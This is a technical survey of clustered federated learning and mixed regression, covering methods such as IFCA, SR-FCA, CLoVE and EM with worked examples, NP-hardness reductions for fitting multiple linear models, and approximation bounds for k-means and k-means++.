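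*Global Convergence of Federated Learning for Mixed Regression* (Su, Xu and Yang, 2022) proves convergence from any starting point when the data is split among clients. A few "anchor" clients, each with slightly more than k examples, provide rough estimates of the k models, and all clients then alternate between assigning data and fitting models. The other clients may have only a handful of examples.

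### Starting with one model per client

Harshvardhan and colleagues proposed a successor to IFCA that needs neither good starting models nor a known k. Their method, SR-FCA, builds clusters from the bottom up:

1. Each client trains its own model. The server links two clients if the distance between their models is at most λ, then forms groups from the links and drops very small ones.
2. The server trains one model per group. For each parameter, it discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, so a few misplaced clients do little damage.
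3. Each client joins the group with the nearest model, and the server merges groups whose models are within λ of each other.

Repeating the last two steps once or twice was enough in their experiments. For neural networks, they replaced the distance between two clients' models with the average loss of each client's model on the other's data.

The theory assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss. The best models for clients in the same cluster may differ slightly, but those for clients in different clusters must be further apart, and λ must lie between the two distances. With n examples per client, the gap between these distances only needs to be on the order of 1/n, ignoring logarithms, while IFCA's theorem requires about n^(−1/5). For 1,000 examples, these are 0.001 and 0.25, ignoring constants.

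The method has its own drawbacks. Its final models have an error on the order of 1/√n, compared with 1/n for IFCA when clients are numerous. The developer has to tune λ instead of choosing k. Each client also needs enough data to train an informative first model, whereas IFCA can work with clients that could never train a model alone.

When the true number of clusters was known, SR-FCA's accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher than IFCA's. The gap was larger on real data. For handwriting from 50 people, SR-FCA reached 84.9%, IFCA 83.0% and a single model 82.0%.

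Another test was to predict the next character in lines from Shakespeare's plays, with each client holding one role's lines. SR-FCA reached 47.7%, IFCA 44.4% and a single model 47.0%. SR-FCA found only one cluster, so its advantage over IFCA came from not splitting the data. The researchers ran IFCA with three, four and five models and averaged the results. With five, two models ended up with no clients.

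### Clustering the losses

IFCA groups clients only by which model fits them best, whereas *CLoVE* (Bhatia, Papadis and colleagues, 2025) uses their losses under all k models. Each client sends the server a vector of these losses, and the server groups the vectors with k-means. It then gives each group a different model, choosing the pairing with the lowest total loss. Training and averaging work as in IFCA.

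This solves the four users' problem. With starting slopes 2 and 3, Ana and Ben each have the loss vector (2.5, 10), and Carla and Dan each have (22.5, 40). K-means easily separates the two pairs. Giving Ana and Ben slope 2 and the others slope 3 would produce a total loss of 5 + 80 = 85, while the reverse produces 20 + 45 = 65. The server therefore chooses the reverse, and the refit gives slopes of 1 and −1. If the server had given each pair the line with the lower loss, both would have received slope 2, and the other line would again have gone unused.

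Loss vectors can't separate groups if each starting model fits all of them equally badly, as two lines with slope 0 would here. They can also separate two clients that follow the same rule if one has noisier labels, because all of that client's losses are then higher by about the difference in noise variance.

Bhatia and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, their method finds the right clusters in the first round with high probability. The proof assumes normal inputs, little noise, true coefficient vectors of length 1 that are about 1 apart, and few clusters compared with the numbers of clients and inputs. It also assumes that the method clusters the square roots of the losses and that k-means starts from suitable centres. The starting models must be perpendicular to each other and have length 1, which is easy to arrange without knowing the true coefficients. After the first round,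 the models approach the true coefficients exponentially fast.

The experiments covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with clients that differed in their inputs, label frequencies or label meanings. CLoVE recovered the true groups perfectly in all 12 tests, while IFCA's adjusted Rand index ranged from 0.55 to 0.92. Both methods received the true number of groups, k. The table shows accuracy when each group swapped some of the class labels.

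| Images | Single model | IFCA | CLoVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.4% | 80.0% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.1% | 67.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.1% | 52.7% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the single model did best even though CLoVE grouped the clients perfectly. Only some labels conflicted, and each client had only about 500 images, so the larger pool of data probably helped more than removing the conflict. On Amazon reviews from four product categories, the single model led by even more, scoring 99.0% compared with 86.8%. Most signs of a positive or negative review are the same in every category.

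### Soft assignment

All the methods so far assign each client to exactly one model in each round. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, instead gives each client a weight for every model, equal to the estimated probability that the client belongs to that model's group. For squared error with normal noise of variance s², the weight of client c for model j is

$$r_{cj}=\frac{\pi_j\,\exp\!\big(-n_cL_c(f_j)/2s^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\pi_l\,\exp\!\big(-n_cL_c(f_l)/2s^2\big)}$$

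Here n_c is the client's number of examples, L_c(f_j) is the model's mean squared error on them, and π_j is the estimated share of clients in group j. The formula is Bayes' rule with π_j as the prior. For a classifier, the exponential becomes the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the client's correct labels.

The second step refits each model on all the data, with each client's loss multiplied by its weight for that model, and sets π_j to the average weight for model j. If the refits are exact, EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under the estimated models and group shares. Like hard assignment, EM can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

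We run EM on the four users with s² = 1, equal initial shares, and starting slopes of 0.1 and −0.1. Ana's weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the first refit gives slopes of 0.76 and −0.76. A second round brings the slopes almost exactly to 1 and −1, which hard assignment reached in one round.

EM does better with the starting slopes 2 and 3. Ana's weight for the second line is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but Carla's is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The refit depends on the relative sizes of these weights, so the second line's slope becomes almost exactly 1. The second line's estimated share of clients is tiny at first but grows each round. After about six rounds, the slopes are very close to −1 and 1.

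This escape can fail when users have more data. The exponent grows with the number of examples, and at about 200 examples per user, Ana's weight is too small for an ordinary 64-bit number. Unless the program works with logarithms, the computer rounds the weight to zero and EM gets stuck, just as hard assignment does. In general, the weights approach 0 and 1 as clients get more data or as s² shrinks, so soft assignment becomes more like hard assignment.

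Hard assignment and EM differ most when membership is uncertain. Suppose half of all examples are normally distributed around 1 and half around −1, both with variance 1, and we assign single examples to two constant models. Hard assignment puts the positive values in one group and the negative values in the other, and the group averages are about 1.17 and −1.17. More data doesn't correct this error, because examples on the opposite side of zero from their own mean always go to the wrong group. EM with the correct variance can recover 1 and −1. The error is smaller when we assign whole clients that each have plenty of data, since few of them end up in the wrong group.

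A weight of one half means we can't tell which group a client belongs to, not that half its data comes from each. If a client's data does come from several groups, the weights have to apply to single examples, and each client needs its own group shares.

### An unknown number of groups

IFCA, CLoVE and ordinary EM all require k in advance. A Bayesian alternative is to put a prior probability on every possible partition and infer k from the data. *DPMM-CFL* (Jaramillo-Civill, Wu and Closas, 2025) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that doesn't fix the number of groups. If we picture the clients arriving one at a time, client i joins an existing group of m clients with probability m/(i − 1 + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(i − 1 + α). Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a larger α produces more groups. With 200 clients and α = 1, as in the paper's experiments, the expected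 number of groups under the prior is about six.

All clients start in one group. In each round, they train their group's model for a few steps and send the result to the server, which compares the parameters of the networks' last layers. The method assumes that these parameters are normally distributed around their group's centre, and that the centres are normally distributed too. The server then proposes splitting a group or merging two, and accepts or rejects each proposal at random, with more probable partitions more likely to be accepted. Finally, it averages the models within each group.

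The developer doesn't have to choose k but still has to set α and the expected spread within a group. The spread has a similar effect to λ in SR-FCA, because a small value makes clients that differ only modestly look like they belong to separate groups.

Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients in ten groups that differed in their label frequencies. The method found about 12 groups on average and beat FeSEM, which runs k-means on model parameters, for almost every number of groups they gave FeSEM. In a second test, where the true number of groups was unknown, the method found about 25, close to the number at which FeSEM did best. FeSEM was slightly more accurate than the method in this test when it used more than 20 groups.

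Bhatia and colleagues compared against only FeSEM, a weak baseline whose adjusted Rand index never exceeded 0.18 in their 12 tests. They did not compare against one model for all the groups, so it is unclear whether separate models were useful.

*A Federated Generalized Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models*, by Ibrahim, Gebraeel and Xie, presents another way to use EM when the number of groups is unknown. Each client runs EM on its own data and computes a region of uncertainty around each group it finds. The server uses these regions to check which groups from different clients overlap. The method suits clients that each hold data from several groups, some of which also appear in other clients' data.

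## Why the best partition into fitted models is NP-hard

Alternating methods can stop at a partition that isn't the best. Trying every partition would find the best one but takes too long with more than a few dozen clients. For linear models, no fast method can find the best partition of every data set unless P equals NP. The proof relies on unusual data with many inputs, so fast methods may still succeed on ordinary data.

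### A large count proves nothing

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to split n clients into two non-empty groups. For 50 clients, that is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. A computer that checked a billion splits per second would need six and a half days to check them all, and 20 trillion years for 100 clients.

But a problem can have a huge number of candidate answers and still be easy. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to order 50 names, yet a computer finds the alphabetical order almost instantly.

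K-means is also easy when all the points lie on a line. Each point belongs to its nearest centre, so every cluster in the best partition is an unbroken run of neighbouring points. Dynamic programming uses this to build the answer from smaller ones. Let D(j, m) be the lowest cost of dividing the first m points into j clusters. The last cluster must start at some point i, so

$$D(j,m)=\min_{i}\big[D(j-1,\,i-1)+\mathrm{cost}(i,\dots,m)\big]$$

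where cost(i, …, m) is the squared error of putting points i to m in one cluster. For example, take the points 0, 10, 21 and 22 with three clusters, where a bad start left Lloyd's algorithm with an error of 50. If 22 is alone in the last cluster, the best division of the other three points costs 50. If 21 and 22 share the last cluster, they cost 0.5 and the other two points cost nothing, so this is the best partition.

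*Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) states that the number of steps is proportional to kn². For 50 points and ten clusters, that is about 25,000 steps, compared with more than 10⁴³ possible partitions. *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem* (2026) reports running times of a fraction of a second.

Dynamic programming also solves the four users' problem, and it works for any number of users. Suppose user c's best slope is w_c and the user's squared inputs sum to S_c. A line with slope w then has a total squared error of S_c(w − w_c)² plus a constant on that user's data. Choosing k lines is therefore k-means on the users' slopes, weighted by S_c.

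*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) gives another efficient algorithm for finding the best partition of clients. It uses Donahue and Kleinberg's model, in which the clients' true values scatter around a common average. The algorithm scores a partition by its expected error, which depends on how many examples each client has, so it doesn't have to fit any models. The search is worthwhile because giving every client its own model can lead to an error arbitrarily many times the lowest possible, and in other cases so can training a single shared model.

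Zhao and colleagues call their search for domains NP-hard because each example's domain number is a discrete variable. Their problem may well be NP-hard, but discrete variables alone don't make it so. Cluster numbers in k-means are also discrete, yet k-means on a line can be solved in polynomial time.

### A proof for two linear models

We can prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for it would also solve another problem already known to be NP-hard. *On the complexity of switching linear regression* (Lauer, 2016) starts from the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. For example, we can split 3, 1 and 2 this way, but not 4, 1 and 1. Yi and colleagues use the same problem under the name SubsetSum.

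The reduction turns a list of p numbers into 2p + 1 examples with p inputs each:

- For each number a_i, there are two examples with the same inputs: 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The output is a_i for one example and 0 for the other.
- One last example has 1 for every input, and its output is half the total of the list.

We then ask whether two linear models without constant terms can fit the data so that each example has zero error under at least one of them. The table shows the examples for 3, 1 and 2, along with the outputs of two models that succeed.

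| Inputs | Correct output | Model with coefficients 3, 0, 0 | Model with coefficients 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model can't give two outputs for the same inputs, so for each number a_i, one model must output a_i and the other 0. These outputs are the models' i-th coefficients because only input i is non-zero. The numbers are therefore split between the two models as coefficients, and each model's other coefficients are zero.

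For the last example, each model outputs the sum of its coefficients. A model fits this example only if its numbers add up to half the total, in which case the other model's numbers do too. Two models can therefore fit every example perfectly if and only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

For 4, 1 and 1, the last output is again 3, but no group of these numbers adds up to 3. The lowest possible total squared error is 0.25. To reach it, one model takes the coefficients 4, 0 and 0 and lowers each by 0.25, which spreads an error of 1 evenly over four examples.

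The lowest loss is zero exactly when an equal split exists, so an algorithm that always found the lowest loss would solve the Partition problem. Because writing down the examples takes almost no time, a fast algorithm for fitting two linear models would give a fast algorithm for Partition, and so for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Yi and colleagues use the inputs above. In their proof, they mistakenly describe the coefficients as 0 or 1. With these inputs the coefficients are 0 or a_i, but the argument still works. Lauer multiplies each pair's inputs by a_i and uses the numbers themselves as the last example's inputs, which makes the coefficients 0 or 1. Lauer also notes that the problem remains NP-hard if we exclude data that two models can fit perfectly.

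### Restrictions that don't remove the hardness

Partition is hard only if the numbers have many digits. Fifty whole numbers no larger than 100 add up to at most 5,000, so a computer can quickly list every total that a group of them can make. This might suggest that the regression problem is hard only for data with unrealistically many digits.

But we can also build hard cases using only zeros and ones. The set splitting problem, which is also NP-hard, is to divide people into two teams so that no trio on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Each person gets a pair of examples as before, with outputs 1 and 0, so each model has coefficient 1 for the members of one team and 0 for everyone else. For each trio, we add an example whose inputs are 1 for its three members and 0 for everyone else, and whose output is 1. If the trio is divided, one team has exactly one of its members, and that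 team's model outputs 1, which fits the example. If all three are on the same team, the models output 3 and 0, so neither fits.

Lauer (2018), in *On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification*, proves that the problem is still NP-hard if a linear rule on the inputs must separate the groups. The partitions discussed above would be useless in practice because they put examples with identical inputs into different groups, so no routing rule based on the input could reproduce them.

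In this version, each number a_i has two examples, one with a_i as its i-th input and one with −a_i, and both have output a_i. An example with all inputs zero lies halfway between each pair and has output 0. If a linear rule put both examples of a pair in one group, it would put the middle one there too, but no linear model can output a_i, 0 and a_i at three evenly spaced points on a line. Each pair must therefore be split between the models, which leads to coefficients of 1 or −1. The last two examples have output 0, and one has all the numbers as its inputs while the other has all their negatives. The models can fit these two only if some choice of signs makes the numbers add up to zero, as in 3 − 1 − 2.

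The problem also remains NP-hard when all of a client's examples must go to the same model. *Algorithms for Generalized Cluster-wise Linear Regression* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a reduction from k-means, which is NP-hard for two clusters when the number of coordinates can grow. The reduction turns each point into a client with one example per coordinate. For instance, the point (5, 2) becomes a client with output 5 for the input (1, 0) and output 2 for the input (0, 1). A linear model with coefficients c₁ and c₂ has a squared error of (5 − c₁)² + (2 − c₂)² on this client, which is the squared distance from the point to a centre at (c₁, c₂). The best models are therefore the best k-means centres. All the clients have the same inputs and differ only in their outputs, so the problem is hard even under pure concept shift.

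These proofs concern linear models, which are easy to fit once we know the groups, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the groups.

### Few inputs make the problem easier

In the reduction, a list of 50 numbers becomes a data set with 50 inputs. If the number of inputs p and the number of models k are fixed, the time needed to solve the problem exactly grows only as a power of the number of examples N.

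This is possible because most ways of grouping the examples can't be optimal. With two models, each example belongs to the one whose output is closer to the correct answer. Two flat surfaces separate the groups: one where the models give the same output, and one where the correct answer lies halfway between their outputs. A flat surface is determined by a few of the points it passes through, so there are only about N^p ways to place one among N examples. An algorithm can try every combination of the two surfaces, fit the models to each resulting grouping and keep the best.

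If two models can fit the data perfectly, a simpler algorithm can try every choice of p examples for each model, because any p examples from one group usually determine that group's model. If a linear rule on the inputs must separate the groups, the algorithm only has to consider the one surface that separates them. The table gives the number of groupings or models to try under Lauer's bounds, ignoring constant factors. The last two columns are for two models and 100 examples.

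| Problem | General bound | Two inputs | Five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any groups, noisy data | N^(2pk(k−1)) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Any groups, perfect fit possible | N^(kp) | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Groups separated by a linear rule | N^(pk(k−1)/2) | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |

The bounds for noisy data assume that the examples are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line when there are two inputs.

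A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With five inputs and 100 examples, the general algorithm may need 10⁴⁰ attempts, far more than the 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide the examples into two groups. It would need fewer attempts than brute force only on larger data sets, where both would be too slow to use.

Branch and bound is more practical. It divides the possible coefficients into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the loss in each. If that bound is above the best loss found so far, the algorithm discards the box. It stops when no remaining box could contain a meaningfully better answer, which proves that the answer it has found is optimal or close to it. *Global optimization for low-dimensional switching linear regression and bounded-error estimation* (2017) solved problems with thousands of examples in seconds this way. The worst-case time is still exponential in the number of inputs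 and models.

### Exact grouping of supermarket products

Park and colleagues studied a realistic version of the client problem. A supermarket chain wanted to forecast each product's weekly sales from discounts and the time of year. The seasonal part alone needed 52 coefficients, one for each week of the year, but each product had only 52 to 129 weeks of data. Products with similar seasonal patterns could share a model, so the task was to group the products so that the models' total squared error was as low as possible.

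Their exact method, column generation, starts with a short list of candidate groups. It chooses groups from the list that together include every product exactly once and minimize the objective. It then searches for a new group that would lower the objective further, adds it to the list and repeats. In their tests, the method reached the best partition when no such group remained. The search for a new group is itself NP-hard.

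Dividing 20 products into two groups took about three hours. With 66 products, the method hadn't finished after ten hours. The error of its best answer by then was 38% above a proven lower bound, although the researchers suspected the bound was loose and the answer nearly optimal.

Three hours is a long time for a problem with only 524,287 possible splits, since brute force would take about as long at 50 splits per second. Column generation is more useful when there are more groups. On simulated data, its running time fell as the number of groups rose from two to four, even though the number of ways to partition 20 products rises from about half a million to 45 billion.

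Approximate methods did nearly as well in much less time. One combined alternating optimisation with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten partitions at once, mixes their models' coefficients and makes random changes to escape poor solutions. On samples of 15 and 20 products, its error was within 2% of the optimum after at most five minutes. On the 66 products, it took less than 20 minutes to get within 1.5% of the answer column generation reached after ten hours.

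A simpler method, which moves one product at a time whenever this lowers the error, was the best on small simulated data sets with two groups but got much worse with more groups. Clustering products by their sales patterns before fitting any models took one to five minutes, but its error was substantially higher than the genetic method's.

Exact methods for ordinary k-means handle much larger data sets. *SOS-SDP* (2021) solved problems with up to 4,177 points. For the larger ones, it allowed a gap of at most 0.1% between its answer and a proven lower bound. K-means is also NP-hard, so NP-hardness alone is a poor guide to the size at which exact methods fail.

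### Is all clustering NP-hard?

*Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (Majumdar, 2026) seems to make separate proofs unnecessary. It considers every utility, meaning a score for partitions that a computer can calculate quickly from the distances between items. The task is to find the partition into k clusters with the highest utility.

The main proof uses graph colouring, which is like asking whether k tables can seat a group of guests when some pairs refuse to sit together. The distance between two guests is 1 if they refuse to share a table and 2 otherwise. Each table is a cluster, and the utility is minus the number of pairs at distance 1 in the same cluster. The highest utility is therefore zero if k tables are enough and negative if they aren't. Deciding whether k tables are enough is NP-hard, so finding the highest utility is too. The paper also gives a second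 utility that is hard to maximise, k-median, which uses the total distance from each item to a central member of its cluster.

This proves that no fast algorithm can maximise every utility, unless P equals NP, but some utilities can be maximised quickly. For example, suppose we want the smallest distance between items in different clusters to be as large as possible. We can start with each item in its own cluster and keep joining the two closest clusters until k remain. This is fast and always finds the best partition.

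The abstract extends the result to "any sufficiently expressive partition utility", but the theorem covers two specific utilities and the broad class that contains them. The paper's hardness claims for ten clustering methods rest on separate proofs or citations, and some concern a different task from the one the method performs. For example, DBSCAN is a fast algorithm that finds dense regions, but the proof is about finding a connected cluster with a required size and density.

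The theorem doesn't cover per-cluster loss either, partly because distances alone don't determine how well a model fits. If we rotate a scatter plot, the distances stay the same, but points on a sloping line may end up on a vertical one, where the same input has many outputs. We could widen the definition to include the coordinates, as the paper does for k-means. The loss of linear models would then count as a utility, because a computer can fit them quickly for any given partition. But a problem isn't hard just because it belongs to a class with some hard members, so we would still need a reduction like Lauer's. Even the wider definition may not cover neural networks, since nobody knows a fast way to calculate their lowest loss for a given partition.

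### Why ordinary data can be easy

The data sets on which fast algorithms fail may look nothing like the data that people collect.

The data in the Partition proof is hard to split correctly because almost none of it helps to identify the groups. With 50 numbers, the first 100 examples fit 2⁴⁹ different pairs of models perfectly. Only the last example distinguishes between these pairs, and it doesn't show which coefficients to change. There are also 100 coefficients and only 101 examples, so even the best pair of models would be of little use for predicting new data.

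With random inputs, every example depends on all the coefficients and gives some evidence about each. This is why Yi and colleagues' method can find a good starting point.

Whole clients are easy to group if each has enough data to estimate its own rule. In the regression with 20 inputs and a noise variance of 1, suppose each client has 100 examples. If we fit a separate model to each client, the squared distance between the fitted coefficients of two clients from the same group averages about 0.5. If the two groups' true coefficients are a squared distance of 4 apart, the average for clients from different groups is about 4.5. Linking clients with similar models, as SR-FCA does, would then find the groups.

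The groups are also easy to find if their inputs are far apart. *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (Kuang and Ooi, 2025) reports that clustering the data first and then fitting a model to each cluster works well in this case. However, the inputs then reveal the group, so separate models are often least needed for the data that is easiest to partition this way.

If the groups' inputs overlap, finding the groups can be hard even for small problems. Standard EM could do badly with only three groups and ten inputs, and running it from more starting points raised the success rate very slowly. In these cases, no way of choosing the starting points was significantly better than choosing them at random.

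Kuang and Ooi point out that if two groups' rules differ little compared with the noise, we can't tell which group a single example came from, even if we know both rules exactly. More computing power doesn't help in this case.

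## How hard k-means is and how close fast algorithms come

K-means is NP-hard too, but researchers know much more about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer. As of December 2026, the best known fast algorithm guarantees a sum of squared distances to cluster centers of at most about 3.67 times the minimum, and guaranteeing less than 1.07 times the minimum is NP-hard. These guarantees apply to distances in embedding space and don't carry over to the loss of models trained on the clusters.

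### Exact answers

The difficulty of k-means depends on the number of clusters k and the number of coordinates d. Dynamic programming finds the best clusters quickly when the data lie on a line (d = 1), but the problem is NP-hard in the plane (d = 2) if k can grow with the data. It is also NP-hard with only two clusters if d can grow.

If the number of clusters k and the number of coordinates d are both fixed, the time needed to solve k-means exactly grows only as a power of the number of points n. Flat surfaces separate the clusters, as with linear models, and a 1994 algorithm by Inaba, Katoh and Imai tries every way to place these surfaces in about n^(kd+1) steps. For 100 points in the plane, that is 10¹⁰ steps for two clusters and 10⁴² for ten. For 100 points with 50 coordinates, two clusters take 10²⁰² steps, far more than trying every split would take.

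*Subexponential Algorithms for Continuous Euclidean k-Means in Subpolylogarithmic Dimension* (Tan, 2026) reviews methods that are faster than trying every split. One handles two clusters of n points in total, in any number of dimensions, in about 1.73ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, provided the coordinates are whole numbers of reasonable size. For 100 points, this is about a million times faster, but it still takes about 6 × 10²³ steps.

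Tan's own algorithm works for any k, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n if the number of coordinates is fixed. It looks for a gap between the sizes of small and large clusters, then uses a grid to handle the small clusters region by region. The improvement is purely theoretical, because by the paper's formula the algorithm falls back on exhaustive search for any data set in the plane with fewer than 2²⁵⁶ points.

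### From guarding corridors to clustering

Suppose a museum places guards at the junctions of its corridors, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or both. Deciding whether k guards are enough is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. *The Hardness of Approximation of Euclidean k-means* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) turns vertex cover into a clustering problem.

Each junction gets a coordinate. Each corridor becomes a point with a 1 in the coordinates of its two junctions and 0 everywhere else. The squared distance between two corridors is 2 if they share a junction and 4 if they don't, so k-means tends to group corridors that share a junction.

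If m corridors all meet at one junction, their mean has a 1 in that junction's coordinate and 1/m in the coordinates of their other ends. Each point is at a squared distance of 1 − 1/m from the mean, so the cluster's sum of squared distances is m − 1. No cluster of m corridors has a smaller sum. The total over k clusters of M corridors is therefore at least M − k. If k guards are enough, making one cluster for each guard achieves this minimum.

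For example, four corridors in a row need two guards, at the second and fourth junctions. Putting the first two corridors in one cluster and the last two in the other gives a cost of 4 − 2 = 2. Five corridors in a ring need three guards, so two clusters cannot achieve a cost of 5 − 2 = 3. The lowest possible cost with two clusters is 3.67.

The one complication is that three corridors forming a triangle have a cost of 2, the same as three that meet at one junction, but no single guard can watch the whole triangle. Awasthi and colleagues therefore used layouts without triangles, for which vertex cover is still hard. In these layouts, the lowest cost is M − k exactly when k guards are enough, so a fast algorithm for k-means would also solve vertex cover.

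The construction also rules out very close approximations. For some small constant ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish layouts that need at most k guards from layouts that need at least (1 + ε)k. In the hard layouts, M is only a constant multiple of k, so the lowest clustering cost is higher in the second case by a fixed percentage, which the proof doesn't specify. An algorithm that always came closer to the minimum than that percentage could tell the two cases apart.

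### How close a fast algorithm can get

Cohen-Addad, Karthik and Lee (2021) show in *Johnson Coverage Hypothesis* that if centres can be anywhere in space, it is NP-hard to guarantee a sum of squared distances below 1.06 times the minimum. Their proof converts a hard problem into k-means using random choices, so strictly speaking, the result assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

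Earlier work had reached a slightly higher factor, 1.07, by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a set of variables with constraints on pairs of them, where each value of one variable in a pair allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from games in which only 1% can. The conjecture also covers any other two percentages strictly between 0 and 100.

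The conjecture has now been proved, so the factor of 1.07 no longer depends on an unproved claim. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof by one of its models on 6 October 2026. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of that release, the full statement is covered by 475 files of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A much higher factor, 1.36, depends on the Johnson Coverage Hypothesis, which generalises the museum problem. Suppose we have committees of z people and choose k groups of z − 1 people, where each group covers every committee that contains it. With z = 2, the committees are corridors and each group is a single guard. The hypothesis is that for large enough z, it is NP-hard to tell whether k groups can cover every committee or whether any k groups must miss about 37% of them. It was still unproved in October 2026,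 when *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) listed the results that depend on it.

Algorithms have improved quickly. The best factor for a polynomial-time algorithm fell from 9 in 2004 to 5.912 in 2022, and an algorithm presented at the STOC conference in 2026 reached 4. In July 2026, Anand, Charikar and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means*, lowered it to 3.694. Byrka and colleagues then reached 11/3, or about 3.667. (Each of these recent factors is really the stated number plus an arbitrarily small constant.)

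Anand and colleagues replace the limit of k centres with a penalty for each centre. Every point has a score that starts at zero, and all scores grow at the same rate. Once a point's score exceeds a multiple of its squared distance to a possible centre, the excess counts towards that centre's penalty. The algorithm opens a centre when the total excess covers the penalty, and a point's score stops growing once it has a centre. A higher penalty leads to fewer centres, so the algorithm can adjust the penalty to get close to k. The scores also give a lower bound on the objective for every possible solution, so the researchers can prove the approximation factor without knowing the best clustering.

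Byrka and colleagues first relax the problem so that the algorithm can open fractions of centres, such as half a centre in each of two places. A computer can solve this version quickly, and its objective value is never higher than the best achievable with whole centres. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a fractional centre at random, opens it fully and closes others that relied on it.

Nobody knows where between 1.07 and 3.667 the true limit lies. If either k or d is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the minimum as we like, although the time may grow rapidly with the precision. Data with clear clusters is also easier. Anand and colleagues call a data set stable if removing one centre raises the lowest cost by at least a certain percentage. This required percentage can shrink slowly as the data grows. For stable data, their approximation factor is 2. The six clients at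 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 are very stable with two clusters, because using only one raises the lowest cost from 4 to 100.

### What k-means++ guarantees

Developers usually run k-means++ followed by Lloyd's algorithm instead of these more complicated methods. The guarantee of k-means++ is weaker because it gets worse as k grows. Reddy's exact bound, with a proof checked in Lean, has a simple formula for 19 or more centres. The expected cost of the starting centres is at most

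$$2\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{k-1}\Big)+2$$

times the minimum. The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H of k − 1, which grows like the logarithm of k. The factor is about 9.1 for 20 centres and 12.4 for 100. For 2 to 18 centres, it is slightly higher than this formula gives, at 5 for two centres, for example. The factor of about 7.9 for ten centres replaces an earlier bound of 21.5.

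Two kinds of data approach these limits. The first, called the hub, is the worst for up to 18 centres. For two centres, it has a huge number of points almost exactly at 0, 1,000 near 1, and one outlier at 2. Good centres near 0 and 1 give a sum of squared distances of about 1, all of it from the outlier.

With k-means++, the first centre almost certainly lands near 0. The 1,000 points near 1 then have a squared distance of about 1 each and the outlier has 4, so the outlier becomes the second centre with probability 4/1,004. The 1,000 points are then about 1 away from both centres, and the cost is about 1,000. This rare case adds about 4 to the expected cost, for a total of about 5. With more centres, Reddy adds distant isolated points that can be drawn instead of the outlier in the remaining draws.

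The second kind, called the reservoir, is the worst for 19 or more centres. It has one large cluster, whose points are all equally far from each other, and k − 1 isolated points at a large squared distance q from everything else. The lowest possible cost is 1, all of it from the large cluster. The first centre almost certainly comes from that cluster, and because it is one of the points instead of their mean, the cluster's cost is 2.

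Each later draw should pick a new isolated point. When j of them are left, they contribute jq to the total squared distance, while the large cluster contributes 2. The next draw therefore returns to the large cluster with a probability of about 2/(jq). An extra centre there leaves one isolated point without a centre, which adds q to the cost, so the chance of this happening adds about 2/j to the expected cost. Summing 2/j for j from 1 to k − 1 and adding the 2 from the large cluster gives the formula above.

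The factors limit the average sum of squared distances over random starts, so a single run can do worse. However, in at least half of all runs, the sum is no more than twice the factor times the minimum. With ten centres and ten runs, the chance that even the best run exceeds 15.8 times the minimum is below 0.1%. These limits still hold after running Lloyd's algorithm, since it never increases the sum.

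### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

To show how slow an exact or very precise algorithm must be, which NP-hardness doesn't do, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three must have its named value. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

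On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic later released its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

multiplied by a power of the formula's size. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH are therefore unproven, although they may still be true. For example, *Almost-Optimal Upper and Lower Bounds for Clustering in Low Dimensional Euclidean Spaces* (Cohen-Addad, Saulpic and colleagues, 2026) gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum and showed, assuming a stronger version of ETH, that its dependence on ε was nearly the best possible. The algorithm still works, but the proof that no algorithm can be much faster is no longer valid.

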